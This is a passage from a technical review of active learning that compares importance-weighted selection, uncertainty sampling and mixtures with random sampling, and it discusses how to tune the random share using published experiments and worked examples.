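| pima | 23.3% | 26.4% | 67.6% | 230 |
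| spambase | 9.0% | 8.9% | 44.2% | 1,380 |
| yeast | 28.8% | 28.6% | 82.2% | 500 |

Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that IWAL substantially reduced the number of labels in every experiment without hurting performance. The result for "letter", a dataset of printed capital letters, fits this conclusion least well. The error rose by 0.8 points even though the method requested three quarters of the labels. For it to request that many, at least two of the ten trees must have disagreed on about 70% of the later items. Such disagreement is common with 26 possible answers and small ensembles, and it is only a rough guide to which items most need labels.

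Most of the differences in the table are small enough to be due to chance. The 3.1-point improvement on "pima" is seven test items, and even the gap on "letter" is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two error rates are treated as independent. The larger problem is that the supervised tree trained on all the labels, so the table doesn't show how well a tree would have done with a random 40% of the labels on "adult", or a random 75% on "letter". If more labels barely helped beyond those points, random sampling might have saved just as many labels.

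### A version without a list of contenders

Keeping a set of contenders has drawbacks beyond the computing cost. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues point out that one mishap, such as an approximation error, can exclude the best classifier for good. Their 2010 algorithm never excludes anything. For each new item it trains twice:

1. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted error on the labels so far.
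2. Find the classifier with the lowest weighted error among those that give the new item the opposite label.
3. Let G be the difference between the two error rates. If G is small, buy the label for certain. Otherwise buy it with a probability that falls as G grows.

The larger G is, the more strongly the existing labels support one answer over the other. The exact probability depends on the number of items seen and on constants the user can tune. The table shows the formula's results with the constants from their experiments.

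| Extra error from the opposite label, G | Chance of a label after 1,000 items | After 10,000 items | After 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 20 points | 100% | 25% | 3.2% |
| 40 points | 59% | 7.9% | 1.0% |

After 100 items, the method still always requests a label unless G exceeds 98 points, so it effectively starts with a random sample and becomes selective later. The probability of requesting a label keeps falling as evidence accumulates, with no fixed floor, but never reaches zero.

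The guarantee still holds because query probabilities are small only where this does little harm. Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every item on which the final classifier differs from the best one had a query probability of at least 1/2. After T items, the final classifier is about as good as one trained by supervised learning on T labels. The limit on the number of labels again has a leading term proportional to θηT. The team can also reuse the weighted labels for a different kind of model later, because the known query probabilities still give unbiased estimates of its error.

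They tested the algorithm with decision trees. As a shortcut for step 2, they changed the answer of the branch that the new item falls into instead of training a second tree. They then compared active and supervised learners with equal numbers of labels, which is fairer than the comparison in the earlier table. The active learner was barely better on 3s against 5s, moderately better on all ten digits, and much better on KDDCUP99, a dataset of network connections. KDDCUP99 has far less noise than the 3s and 5s, which fits the theory that savings shrink as η grows.

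### Where large neural networks break the assumptions

The bound in Theorem 1 includes the logarithm of the number of allowed classifiers. A network with a million parameters of 16 bits each has $2^{16{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings, whose logarithm is about 11 million. To bring every estimate within 5 points of the truth, the theorem would require about nine billion items even if the team labelled all of them. With a floor of 0.1, it would require about 900 billion. Measures such as the VC dimension can replace the count, but they are also enormous for large networks.

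Loss-weighting fails because, as with Hanneke's first method, networks that fit all the old labels can disagree about almost any new item, so the rule requests nearly every label. The 2010 algorithm has the same problem, because G stays near zero. Both proofs also require finding the network with the lowest weighted error, which training does not guarantee.

Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making*, avoid counting classifiers. Their proof imagines that each item arrives with a twin drawn from the same population, and that a fair coin decides which of the two the learner sees. If the finished model does noticeably better on items it has seen, its losses reveal something about how the coins fell. Let $I_t$ be the amount of information that the weighted loss on one twin reveals about coin t. For IWAL with a floor, the average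 gap between the true loss and the weighted training loss is at most

$$\frac{2}{p_{min}T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sqrt{2I_t}.$$

This bound applies to any training procedure, including one that never finds the minimum. A model that learns a general pattern reveals little about individual items, so its bound is small however many parameters it has. But the bound can be weak. At $p_{min}$ = 0.1, it is 89 percentage points even if $I_t$ is only 0.001 for every item, and $I_t$ can be as high as 0.69. Items without labels reveal nothing, which lowers $I_t$ when labels are rare. The bound also holds only on average over many repetitions, not for the single run that a team does, and it requires bounded losses. It limits how far off the training loss can be, but not how much worse the model is than the best one.

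Other theorists have designed new algorithms for neural networks instead of extending IWAL. *Interactive Machine Learning* presents what it describes as the first active learning algorithms for neural networks that need close to the fewest possible labels. When the model can abstain from predicting, these algorithms need exponentially fewer labels than passive learning.

Even if a network could meet the theorems' conditions, the importance weights might have little effect on it. When a model is too small to fit every training label, the weights determine which mistakes it avoids. But a large network can often fit them all, and its weighted error is then zero whatever the weights are. Minimising that error therefore gives no reason to prefer one such network over another.

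*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tested this question by training networks to tell cats from dogs. The 17 versions had weights ranging from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights mattered early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data most versions labelled about the same proportion of images as cats. Byrd and Lipton trained each version from nine random starting points and took the majority vote. On average, 82% of the versions then agreed about a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their starting point. The weights also lost their effect on a language model that judged whether two sentences had the same meaning.

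Penalising large parameters (L2 regularisation) restored some of the effect, but dropout, another common way to reduce overfitting, did not. With an L2 penalty, a label's influence depends on the penalty's strength as well as the label's inclusion probability. Byrd and Lipton weighted whole classes, so the results may differ somewhat for weights on individual items.

Wang and Chatterji (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, trace the problem to the loss function. Logistic loss and similar losses fall exponentially as a prediction becomes more confident. In their theory and experiments, the weights remained effective with losses that fall more slowly, as a power of the confidence. Reward models usually train with logistic loss on differences in reward, so they can have the same problem if training continues until they fit every pair.

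Stopping early is a simpler remedy. In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a small network on four digits, two with 100 examples each and two with only ten each. The network learned to tell the two rare digits apart only around step 183 without weights, but with weights it was improving on all four by step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, both kinds of training reach the same solution, so the weights change only the order and speed of learning.

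A team can also keep most of the network fixed and train only its last layer. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025) studies how to set the importance weights in this case, when the data can't be fitted perfectly and the weights still affect the result. If the fixed part was trained without the new labels, the last layer is a linear classifier of the kind that Beygelzimer and colleagues analysed. But it needs to have few inputs compared with the number of labels. With 4,000 inputs and 1,000 labels, it can usually fit every label exactly, and the importance weights lose their effect again.

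## What have experiments with mixed selection found?

Few experiments have directly tested choosing a share of the items at random, and most of those trained small classifiers on tabular data. They support the claim that a small random share does little harm, but the evidence that it fixes the worst failures of uncertainty-based selection is weaker.

### A tenth of the labels at random

In *A More Robust Baseline for Active Learning by Injecting Randomness to Uncertainty Sampling*, Lu, Li and Lin report that adding randomness improves uncertainty sampling where it does worse than random sampling, and preserves its advantage where it does better. Mixing in only 10% random items was competitive on many benchmark datasets. In their analysis, the random items offset the bias of uncertainty sampling but add a little variance.

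They presented this work at a workshop in 2023. The abstract contains no dataset names or accuracies, and Lu's list of publications doesn't include a longer version, so it is hard to tell how fully the fix worked or what drawbacks it had.

A benchmark from the same group shows how large an advantage over random sampling uncertainty sampling had, which mixing in random items could reduce. Lu, Li and Lin (2023), in *Re-Benchmarking Pool-Based Active Learning for Binary Classification*, compared 17 selection strategies by training a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on the items each one chose. Every run started with 20 randomly chosen labeled items and continued until the whole pool was labeled. The score was the average accuracy over the run. On the Sonar dataset, uncertainty sampling scored 77.6% and random sampling 74.6%. On Heart the scores were 81.6% and 80.5%, and on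 Tic both were 87.2%.

Both methods end each run with the same training set, so these averages understate the difference at small budgets. Still, if choosing 10% of the items at random removed a tenth of the advantage, the loss would be about 0.3 points on Sonar and almost nothing on Tic.

More than half of the 17 strategies had no significant advantage over random sampling. Uncertainty sampling was competitive on most datasets, but it did worse when one kind of model chose the items and another kind trained on them. *An Expanded Benchmark That Rediscovers and Affirms the Edge of Uncertainty Sampling* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) again found uncertainty sampling ahead on tabular data.

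Results for neural networks are less stable. *Towards Robust and Reproducible Active Learning Using Neural Networks* (2020) compared several types of active learning under identical conditions and found that their gains over random sampling were inconsistent. A small gain from a mixture in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that mixing helps. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (2026), which tests logistic regression on three tabular datasets, recommends repeated paired runs and a comparison with random sampling at every label budget.

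### Forty-five random labels after a biased start

The most detailed published comparison is *On weighted uncertainty sampling in active learning* (Jethava, 2019), which covers 22 datasets. Each run started from a deliberately unrepresentative set of 100 labels, half from the majority class and half from the minority class. People often balance a starting set this way when one class is rare. Each method then chose 30 items a round for 30 rounds, adding 900 labels.

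Jethava compared four methods: random sampling, top-k selection by entropy, a mixture with α = 0.05, and random sampling in proportion to entropy. In the mixture, only about 45 of the 900 labeled items were chosen at random.

Top-k selection did worse than random sampling on seven of the 22 datasets. The table gives the final accuracy on those seven, averaged over five runs. (Names that begin with "oml" are numbered datasets.)

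| Dataset | Random | Top-k | α = 0.05 | In proportion to entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| covtype | 69.5% | 55.4% | 59.8% | 69.4% |
| oml-4541 | 59.3% | 56.6% | 57.5% | 59.0% |
| oml-1169 | 62.1% | 59.5% | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| oml-1471 | 63.4% | 62.5% | 63.9% | 64.9% |
| oml-155 | 61.1% | 60.8% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| oml-40668 | 77.0% | 76.8% | 77.4% | 77.3% |
| oml-151 | 75.9% | 75.8% | 76.3% | 76.1% |

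The 5% share raised accuracy above that of random sampling on four of the seven datasets, but top-k selection had trailed by less than a point on those four. On the other three, where it had trailed by more, the mixture closed only about a third to a half of the gap. On covtype it was still almost ten points behind random sampling.

Across 22 datasets, the mixture beat top-k selection on 18, tied on two, and lost by at most 0.03 points on the other two. If the random share made no difference, the mixture would win on at least 18 of the 20 datasets without a tie about once in 5,000 times. Most of the gains were tiny, though, and the two methods were within half a point of each other on 14 datasets. Including 45 random labels did little harm, but it made up for only part of top-k selection's largest losses.

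Jethava tested only a 5% random share. A larger share might have recovered more on covtype, so the result neither confirms nor refutes the claim that 10% is enough.

### Adding noise to the scores

Sampling in proportion to entropy did much better in the worst cases. It never scored more than 0.4 points below random sampling or more than one point below top-k selection. Its average accuracy over the 22 datasets was 84.0%, compared with 83.6% for random sampling, 83.6% for the 5% share, and 83.1% for top-k selection. Nearly all of its lead over the 5% share came from the covtype dataset, without which both methods averaged 84.7%.

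To choose a batch this way, the program draws a random number a between 0 and 1 for each item, computes $a^{1/u}$, where u is the item's entropy, and picks the items with the largest results. This takes one pass through the pool. It is also the same as adding noise to the scores and then applying top-k selection. Taking logarithms twice, which doesn't change the order of the items, gives

$$-\ln\left(-\ln a^{1/u}\right) = \ln u - \ln(-\ln a).$$

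The first term on the right is the logarithm of the uncertainty score, and the second is random noise from a Gumbel distribution. Jethava's table therefore directly compares choosing a fixed share of items at random with adding noise to the scores.

*Stochastic Batch Acquisition* tests noisy scores on deep networks to address a different problem, redundancy within a batch. When a model scores the pool once and people label the top k items, those items can be near-copies of each other. After the first label, the model might no longer be uncertain about the rest, but top-k selection doesn't account for this. *A Simple Baseline for Batch Active Learning with Stochastic Acquisition Functions*, an earlier version of the work, attributes the poor performance of such batches to their lack of variety. Sampling by score or by rank makes the batch more varied. It performed as well as BatchBALD and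 BADGE, two methods that choose a batch as a whole, with orders of magnitude less computation. These results show that noise can replace computationally heavy batch methods, but not whether it is better than choosing a share of the items at random.

The two approaches differ in how likely they are to select confident mistakes for labeling. The table shows an item's chance of getting a label, as a percentage of its chance under plain random sampling. It assumes two possible labels, an average entropy of 0.6 bits in the pool, and an item too certain for top-k selection to pick.

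| Model's confidence in the item | In proportion to entropy | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 78% | 5% | 20% |
| 99% | 13% | 5% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 1.9% | 5% | 20% |
| 99.99% | 0.2% | 5% | 20% |

Noise gives more labels to items on which the model is moderately confident, and a random share gives more to those on which it is extremely confident. (Jethava's algorithm also adds a small constant to the predicted probabilities, which keeps every score above zero. The table leaves this out.)

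This may explain the result on covtype. On a hard dataset, a well-calibrated model is unsure about almost every item, so the entropies are nearly equal and sampling in proportion to them is close to random sampling. In the three cases where top-k selection lost most, the accuracies of proportional and random sampling were within 0.4 points of each other. On an easy dataset, most entropies are low, and proportional sampling concentrates on the few uncertain items. The amount of randomness therefore adjusts to the difficulty of the data, but unlike selecting a share of the items at random, this method relies on the model's confidence being roughly right.

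Some other methods use random sampling but don't protect against confident mistakes. *Active, Continual Fine Tuning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Reducing Annotation Efforts* (2018) draws items at random from a shortlist of the highest-scored candidates, so items off the shortlist can't be chosen. *Concepts Worth Having* (2026) draws a random part of the training data first and then picks the most uncertain labels within it, to avoid labelling uncertain items that are close together. If the team in the running example drew 5,000 of its 100,000 pairs at random and labelled the 1,000 most uncertain of those, pairs outside roughly the most uncertain fifth of the pool would almost never be labelled.

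### When plain random sampling is better than any mixture

The 5% share did better than both random sampling and top-k selection on 15 of Jethava's 22 datasets, although often by only a few hundredths of a point.

*Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* reports that, in experiments on data with many features, the coin-flip rule did worse than random sampling at a range of values of α. Raising α only moved the results from those of uncertainty sampling towards those of random sampling. The rule also did worse than random sampling when it used the margins of an ideal classifier instead of the one trained so far, so better uncertainty scores would not have solved the problem.

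For data like this, the damage from uncertainty sampling falls in proportion to the random share α, so the best choice is α = 1, which means choosing every item at random. This is consistent with the earlier fallback guarantee, which ensures only that the team does about as well as it would with αn random labels. It conflicts with the claim that 10% randomness is enough to fix uncertainty sampling, if that claim is meant to apply generally. Both findings may be right for their own data, since the first concerns high-dimensional problems and the second a set of standard benchmarks.

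*EV9V* (2026) varies the share of random selection, but its results give little help with choosing that share. It trains a classifier on heart ultrasound videos and uses a coin flip to decide which segments of a video to use. It tries values of α, which sets the share, from 0.1 to 1. Accuracy was highest at α = 0.8 on the validation set (95.0%) and at α = 0.4 on the test set (94.5%), which suggests that the differences between neighbouring values are mostly chance. The experiment is also at most an analogy for active learning, because its rule favours segments about which the model is most certain and doesn't decide which items to label.

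### Graphs and planted items

Berberidis and Giannakis studied graphs in which connected items tend to have the same label, such as networks of scientific papers linked by citations. They report that sometimes selecting an item at random, with a probability that shrinks over time, can greatly improve uncertainty sampling, but they give no figures.

One of their other tests shows why some exploration is useful. On a grid of 100 points, one class occupied two separate squares. A method that chose points to reduce the expected error often got stuck in one square and didn't explore the rest of the grid. So the missed cluster effect also occurs with methods other than uncertainty sampling.

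Berberidis and Giannakis rejected the coin flip for their own selection rules, objecting that a random draw ignores the structure of the graph and treats the model's predictions as if they carried no information. Instead, they mixed an even guess into the predictions before computing the scores, which makes confident predictions matter less early on. The even guess has a weight of 1/√t at label number t. At the 25th label the weight is 0.2, so a predicted probability of 99% counts as 89%.

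With this adjustment, their methods roughly matched or slightly beat the best existing ones on two citation networks and a network of political blogs. They also ran ten to a hundred times faster than the slowest, mostly because they don't retrain the model for every candidate. The experiments compared whole methods, so they don't measure how much the adjustment itself helped.

Mixing in random sampling can also protect against an attacker who wants to waste labels. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Learning*, simulated an attacker who adds one item to the pool before each choice. The attacker takes existing items, moves them onto the model's current decision boundary, and plants the one whose label would be least useful. For images of the digits 5 and 6, some planted items look like one digit drawn over the other. Uncertainty sampling picks the planted item every time, so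 the attack works even if every label is correct.

On a simple two-dimensional problem, the attack harmed the model for about the first 15 labels, and then the model recovered. On the digit images, which have 784 pixels each, the attack delayed learning much more. Miller and colleagues then let a second rule choose some of the items. Under attack, accuracy improved as the second rule's share of the choices rose from a quarter to three quarters. Without an attack, its share made little difference.

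The second rule in these mixtures was mainly one that picks the item expected to improve the model most, so the results are only indirect evidence for mixing in random sampling. Purely random sampling also withstood the attack, but on the digits it did poorly when there was no attack. A uniform draw would rarely pick a planted item from a large pool. But at α = 0.1, about nine in ten labels would still go to planted items, so protecting against this attack takes a much larger random share than protecting against an occasional blind spot. Miller and colleagues ran only ten trials of each method, on pools of about 200 items.

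### Should training use the importance weights?

Most active learning experiments train on the selected items without weighting them. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited papers that build on a well-known 2017 study of active learning for images. Only two mentioned the resulting bias, and neither corrected it.

To find out whether correction helps, the researchers trained the same kinds of model with and without LURE, the weighting method for labels collected one at a time. In their simplest test, they fitted a straight line to data with a curved pattern. The selection rule chose unusual points more often, which pulled the unweighted line towards them. With weights, even a few labels gave a line close to the one they would have got by labelling the whole pool.

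The result for neural networks was the opposite. Farquhar and colleagues trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on images of handwritten digits, with some digits rarer than others and some labels wrong. The weights made the network's loss on new images slightly but significantly worse, and reduced its accuracy a little more. They repeated the comparison on images of clothing, on a balanced set of digits and with another way of estimating uncertainty, and the results with weights were similar to or slightly worse than those without. The weights failed to improve the results even though they removed the bias from estimates of the loss.

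They explain this by two biases that usually have opposite signs. One is overfitting bias, which makes the training loss too low. They measure it as

$$B = r - \hat R(\theta^*),$$

where r is the true loss and $\hat R(\theta^*)$ is the LURE-weighted training loss of the trained model. Items chosen for their uncertainty are harder than average, which makes the unweighted training loss too high. Suppose the true loss is 0.50, overfitting lowers the training loss by 0.20, and the choice of items raises it by 0.15. The unweighted training loss is then 0.45. Weighting removes the second bias and leaves 0.30, which is further from the truth.

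Their measurements fit this account. For the straight line, overfitting bias was small compared with selection bias, so removing selection bias helped. For the digits, the two biases were similar in size and partly cancelled. For the clothing images, overfitting bias was much larger, and correcting for selection made little difference.

If this is the whole explanation, weights should help a network that hardly overfits. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021) tested that prediction in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*. A depth uncertainty network averages the predictions of networks with different numbers of layers. It relies mostly on shallow, simple ones while data is scarce and shifts towards deeper ones as labels arrive. On standard regression datasets, it overfitted less than one of the network types that Farquhar and colleagues had used.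 In 40 runs on each of nine datasets, the weights again removed the bias from the estimated loss but had no effect on performance on new data.

How much this weakens the original explanation depends on which bias was larger, and the paper is inconsistent about that. Murray and colleagues base their argument on selection bias being larger, but in one passage they report that overfitting bias was larger on the datasets they show. If that passage is right, the original explanation also predicts little benefit from the weights.

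They propose instead that, in a flexible network, the variance that importance weights add may cancel out the benefit of removing the bias. A straight line is so constrained that the extra variance hardly matters. They also argue that overfitting is a form of variance, which always adds to a model's error and so can't cancel a bias. This is a good objection to simply adding the two numbers, although a training loss closer to the truth might still lead to a better model. Byrd and Lipton's finding that weights gradually lose their effect on large networks suggests a third explanation, and no experiment here distinguishes between the three.

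The experiments also used very different selection rules. Murray and colleagues note that the rule in the straight-line test was far closer to top-k selection than their own, so it gave some items almost no chance of being labeled. The difference in results between linear models and networks may therefore be partly due to the selection rule as well as the model.

For a team with a large network, the sensible default is to weight the labelled items when evaluating the model but not when training it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend weights for evaluation. In training, they expect weights to help most when the model overfits little, and less when the pool differs from the data the model will be used on.

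The two choices don't conflict, as long as the team records each item's inclusion probability and keeps the test labels out of training. If the team gave each pair its own probability, it could set aside 200 of its 1,000 labels at random for testing and train on the other 800. Setting aside a random fifth multiplies every test label's weight by five, but this factor cancels when the team divides by the sum of the weights. The team could also train a second model with weights and use the weighted test to choose between the two models. If it instead split each batch between random and uncertain pairs, a random fifth of the labels would include only about 40 random pairs, so it should take its test labels from the random share.

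## How large should the random share be?

When the goal is to measure something about a pool, the best random share is the one that gives the smallest variance. We can find this share exactly in the two-group example. The model there is wrong on 2% of the sure group (90% of the pool) and on 30% of the rest, and the uncertainty-based rule g gives the sure group only 1% of its labels.

With a random share of α, the sure group gets a fraction s = 0.01 + 0.89α of the labels. The variance per label is then

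$$\frac{0.0162}{s} + \frac{0.003}{1-s} - 0.0023.$$

The first term comes from mistakes in the sure group and the second from mistakes in the unsure group. Their sum is smallest when s/(1 − s) equals the square root of 0.0162/0.003, which is 2.32. The sure group should therefore get 70% of the labels, which requires α = 0.77. The variance is then 0.031, compared with 0.046 for all-random labels and 0.088 at α = 0.2. A thousand labels chosen with α = 0.77 have an effective sample size of 1,482.

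The best random share falls as g tracks the model's mistakes more closely. In the table, only the fraction of labels that g gives to the sure group changes. The last three columns give the effective sample size of 1,000 labels.

| Labels that g gives to the sure group | Best α | At α = 0 | At α = 0.2 | At α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.77 | 28 | 522 | 1,178 |
| 10% | 0.75 | 280 | 713 | 1,266 |
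| 37.5% | 0.62 | 1,000 | 1,228 | 1,456 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 1,419 | 1,471 | 1,460 |
| 70% | 0 | 1,482 | 1,468 | 1,387 |

The third row shows the result for a perfectly calibrated model, meaning one whose estimated chance of error is correct for every item. If g samples in proportion to that chance, the sure group gets 0.018/0.048 = 37.5% of the labels. g alone is then exactly as good as random sampling, and the best mix still has a random share of 62%.

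Let e be the chance that the model is wrong about an item, and μ the average of e over the pool. Sampling in proportion to e multiplies an item's chance of being labeled by e/μ, compared with uniform sampling. The variance depends on the average of e divided by this multiplier. That ratio is μ for every item, so its average is μ. Under uniform sampling the multiplier is 1, so the average is also μ and the variance is the same.

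The ideal rule samples items in proportion to the square root of e. In this example, an unsure item is 15 times as likely to be wrong as a sure one, so it should be about four times as likely to get a label. Good uncertainty scores therefore don't justify setting α to zero unless the rule also converts them into sampling probabilities correctly.

This applies to rules that give each item its own probability. In a split batch, the top-scored labels provide almost no information about the rest of the pool, so the best random share for measurement is close to 1.

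### Tuning the share on past labels

Zrnic and Candès use their averaged rule to estimate quantities such as the average label in a pool, correcting a model's predictions f(X) with the labels that people supply. The estimate has variance

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(Y) + E\left[(Y-f(X))^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi(X)}-1\right)\right]\right).$$

Only the part with 1/π(X) depends on the selection rule. With yes-or-no labels and predictions, the squared error is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the best α is the same as for estimating the model's error rate.

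To tune α, they take items that already have labels and choose the value that minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{(Y_i - f(X_i))^2}{\pi^{(\alpha)}(X_i)},$$

where $\pi^{(\alpha)}$ is the averaged rule with share α. Each mistake adds one over its inclusion probability, and correct predictions add nothing. The calculation needs no new labels, so a team can simply try every value from 0 to 1 in small steps.

In the two-group example, 1,000 random past labels would contain about 18 mistakes in the sure group and 30 in the unsure group, which gives α = 0.77. Chance variation in the sure group's count doesn't change α much. With 10 mistakes in that group instead of 18, α would be 0.70, and with 26 it would be 0.82.

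But with only 100 past labels, there is a 16% chance that the 90 from the sure group include no mistakes, in which case the formula picks α = 0, the worst possible choice. The formula can also pick a poor α if the past labels came from uncertainty sampling and carry no weights, or if the model trained on them. In their survey experiment, Zrnic and Candès tuned α on the model's training data, which may have hidden some of the model's confident mistakes.

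They used quite different random shares in their three experiments with a fixed model. The last column gives the reduction in labels needed to reach the same precision as uniform sampling with the same model.

| What they estimated | Random share | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Biden's and Trump's political messaging | tuned | about 25% |
| How income varies with age, controlling for sex | 0.001 | over 60% |
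| The link between two properties of proteins | 0.5 | 20–25% |

A 25% saving means that 1,000 labels are as useful as about 1,333 sampled uniformly. The tiny random share in the income experiment makes sense because a second model predicted the size of each error and rarely gave very small values. For a numerical outcome like income, sampling in proportion to the predicted size of the error is close to ideal. The other two experiments used scores that are proportional to the chance of a mistake when the model is well calibrated, and sampling with such scores benefits from a larger random share.

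The two-group table supports Zrnic and Candès's default of 0.5 when there are no past labels, since half-random sampling does better than fully random sampling in every row. But the default can fail. If g never picked an item that the model gets wrong, 1,000 labels would have an effective sample size of a little under 500.

### Allowing for bad error estimates

Li and colleagues tune the share without past data and try to protect against a bad estimate of the model's errors. They start with a burn-in, a first batch in which every item is labelled and counts towards the budget. They train an error predictor, $\hat e(x)$, which estimates how far off the model is on any item. They then choose the point between the uncertainty-based rule and the uniform rule that minimises the sum of $\hat e^2(X_i)/\pi^{(\alpha)}(X_i)$ over the whole pool. This point would give the smallest variance if $\hat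 e$ were right.

Li and colleagues call the route between the two rules a budget-preserving path because the expected number of labels is the same at every point on it. The averaged rule of Zrnic and Candès is the straight-line path. Li and colleagues prove that the variance is a convex function of α for this path and the two others they study, so it has a single minimum that a simple search can find.

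Their proof also shows that, on the straight-line path, some α below 1 is better than purely random sampling if the uncertainty-based rule gives mistakes a higher average chance of being labeled than it gives items in general. A team can check this on randomly chosen items that have been labeled, by comparing the average uncertainty score of the mistakes with the average for all items.

There is a circularity when the selection rule itself comes from $\hat e$. If items get labels in proportion to $\hat e$, that rule looks ideal according to $\hat e$, and the search always returns α = 0 however bad the predictor is. Li and colleagues therefore look for the share that does best in the worst case:

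$$\min_\alpha\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2 \le c}\ \sum_i \frac{\hat e^2(X_i)+\epsilon_i}{\pi^{(\alpha)}(X_i)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the mistake in the estimate for item i, and c limits the total size of these mistakes (the square root of the sum of their squares). The inner maximum equals the original sum plus

$$c\sqrt{\sum_i \frac{1}{\pi^{(\alpha)}(X_i)^2}}.$$

This extra term is a penalty on small inclusion probabilities. It grows with c, and a large enough c pushes α towards 1.

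The two-group example shows how much depends on c. Suppose the error predictor is right about the unsure group but estimates the sure group's error rate at nearly zero, and g again gives the sure group 1% of its labels. The table expresses c as the typical mistake the team allows for in an item's estimated error rate.

| Allowance for mistakes | Chosen α |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| 0.2 percentage points | 0.47 |
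| 2 points | 0.78 |
| 20 points | 0.96 |

The predictor's typical mistake is 1.9 points, and an allowance of that size gives nearly the best α, but the team doesn't know this number. Li and colleagues set c by cross-validation and acknowledge that a poor choice can make the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

Their main theorem shows that if the estimated share converges to the best one on the path as the data grow, the final estimate has a limiting variance no larger than at either end of the path. The variance is strictly smaller than at both ends if the best share is unique and lies between 0 and 1. The convergence requires the error predictor to become accurate everywhere, so the theorem doesn't directly cover the worst-case version, which exists because the predictor may be bad. The support for that version comes from experiments.

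#### Which path to take

Li and colleagues recommend the geometric path, which did best of the three in their survey experiment. On this path the chance of a label is proportional to $\pi_u^{1-\alpha}$, with no probability floor. At α = 0.5, the first section's preference pair with a reward gap of 10 has a 1 in 200 chance of a label on the straight line, but roughly 1 in 6,000 on the geometric path.

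At α = 0.5, the geometric path takes the square root of the scores, which is the ideal rule for a well-calibrated model with yes-or-no labels. This may partly explain its good results.

A team can have both by taking square roots first and then averaging with the uniform rule. In the two-group example with a calibrated model, this floor at α = 0.2 lowers the effective sample size only slightly, from 1,482 to 1,468. The floor also offers protection if the model turns out not to be calibrated.

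#### Results in effective sample size

In a small constructed example in Li and colleagues' appendix, the error predictor predicted 0.5 for errors of about 1 and 2.5 for errors of about 2. With 1,400 labels, sampling in proportion to the predicted errors had an effective sample size of 1,213, which is worse than uniform sampling. The worst-case method reached 1,491. If the items are spread evenly over the range in the example, no rule could do better than about 1,497, so the method got nearly all of the possible gain over uniform sampling, though that gain was under 7%.

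The experiments on real data showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues varied the length of the burn-in when estimating approval of Biden's messaging. After a short burn-in, sampling by predicted error had a much higher variance than uniform sampling, and it became better than uniform sampling only as the burn-in grew. The worst-case method was never worse than either. Its α was large when there were few burn-in labels and smaller when there were more. Census data on age and income gave similar results.

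They also tested three text-annotation tasks: estimating how many news articles lean right, how hedging affects the politeness of a request, and how many headlines contain misinformation. They prompted GPT-4o for predictions and its confidence in each, and used one minus that confidence as the uncertainty score. Language models are often overconfident, which makes some inclusion probabilities tiny. The worst-case method was essentially never worse than uniform or uncertainty-based sampling, and on some tasks it beat both by a wide margin.

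Li and colleagues compared tuning α only with the two extremes, α = 0 and α = 1, and not with a fixed share of 0.5. Their experiments therefore show that tuning is safer than plain uncertainty-based sampling, but not that it is worth the extra effort over always using 0.5. Searching in steps of 0.1 instead of 0.01 made almost no difference, so α doesn't need to be tuned finely.

### Is all-random sampling just as good?

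Sfyraki and Wang (2026) challenge the default of 0.5 in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*. They ran Zrnic and Candès's public code on the same election survey and changed only the random share. All-random sampling (α = 1) gave slightly narrower intervals than a share of 0.5. On politeness scores, wine ratings and a synthetic dataset, it was about as good as a share of 0.5, and often a little better.

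In one of the original experiments with retraining, which used survey data, the savings probably came from retraining rather than from the choice of items. Zrnic and Candès set α = 0.5, started with a model trained on only ten labels, and retrained it after every 100 new ones. They reported savings of about 30% to 35% over uniform sampling, but their uniform baseline kept the original ten-label model throughout. When Sfyraki and Wang retrained the model on uniformly sampled labels as well, the advantage disappeared.

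Sfyraki and Wang also offer a theory. They consider rules that set the chance of a label, $p_t$, before looking at item t. Such a rule may use everything learned from earlier items. The part of the variance that it controls is

$$\frac{1}{p_t}E\left[(Y_t-f_t(X_t))^2\right],$$

which always falls as $p_t$ rises. The best choice is therefore the highest value that the budget allows, n/N, for every item. They prove a bound for an online learning method that adjusts $p_t$ as labels come in, and show that it has to approach this constant.

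The argument is correct, but it doesn't show that good uncertainty scores are useless. A rule that ignores the current item has to give sure and unsure items the same chance of being labeled, whatever it has learned. In the two-group example, its variance would stay at 0.046, while a rule that uses the item can reach 0.031. Sfyraki and Wang suggest that unreliable scores alone may not explain their results, but a theory without scores for the current item can't show whether that's true.

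A simpler explanation is that there may have been little to gain. Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of one half of a pool and 20% of the other half. Even a rule based on these exact rates would make 1,000 labels worth only about 1,030 random ones. The interval would be less than 2% narrower, and slightly noisy scores could easily cancel that gain. Training on uniformly sampled labels may also have produced a better model along the way. In addition, the rule for spreading the budget over time sometimes lowers an item's chance of being labeled for a reason unrelated to the item, namely that earlier spending ran ahead of schedule.

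Experiments with a fixed model give a cleaner comparison, and they favour mixing. The protein experiment saved 20% to 25% of the labels at α = 0.5. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* uses α = 0.3 throughout and reports savings of about 10% over uniform sampling in two tasks, one on changes in haemoglobin around surgery and one on how well a language model orders news articles by political leaning. The gain varies a lot between datasets, so a team should test its own scores before relying on either value of α.

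### Shares that change as labels arrive

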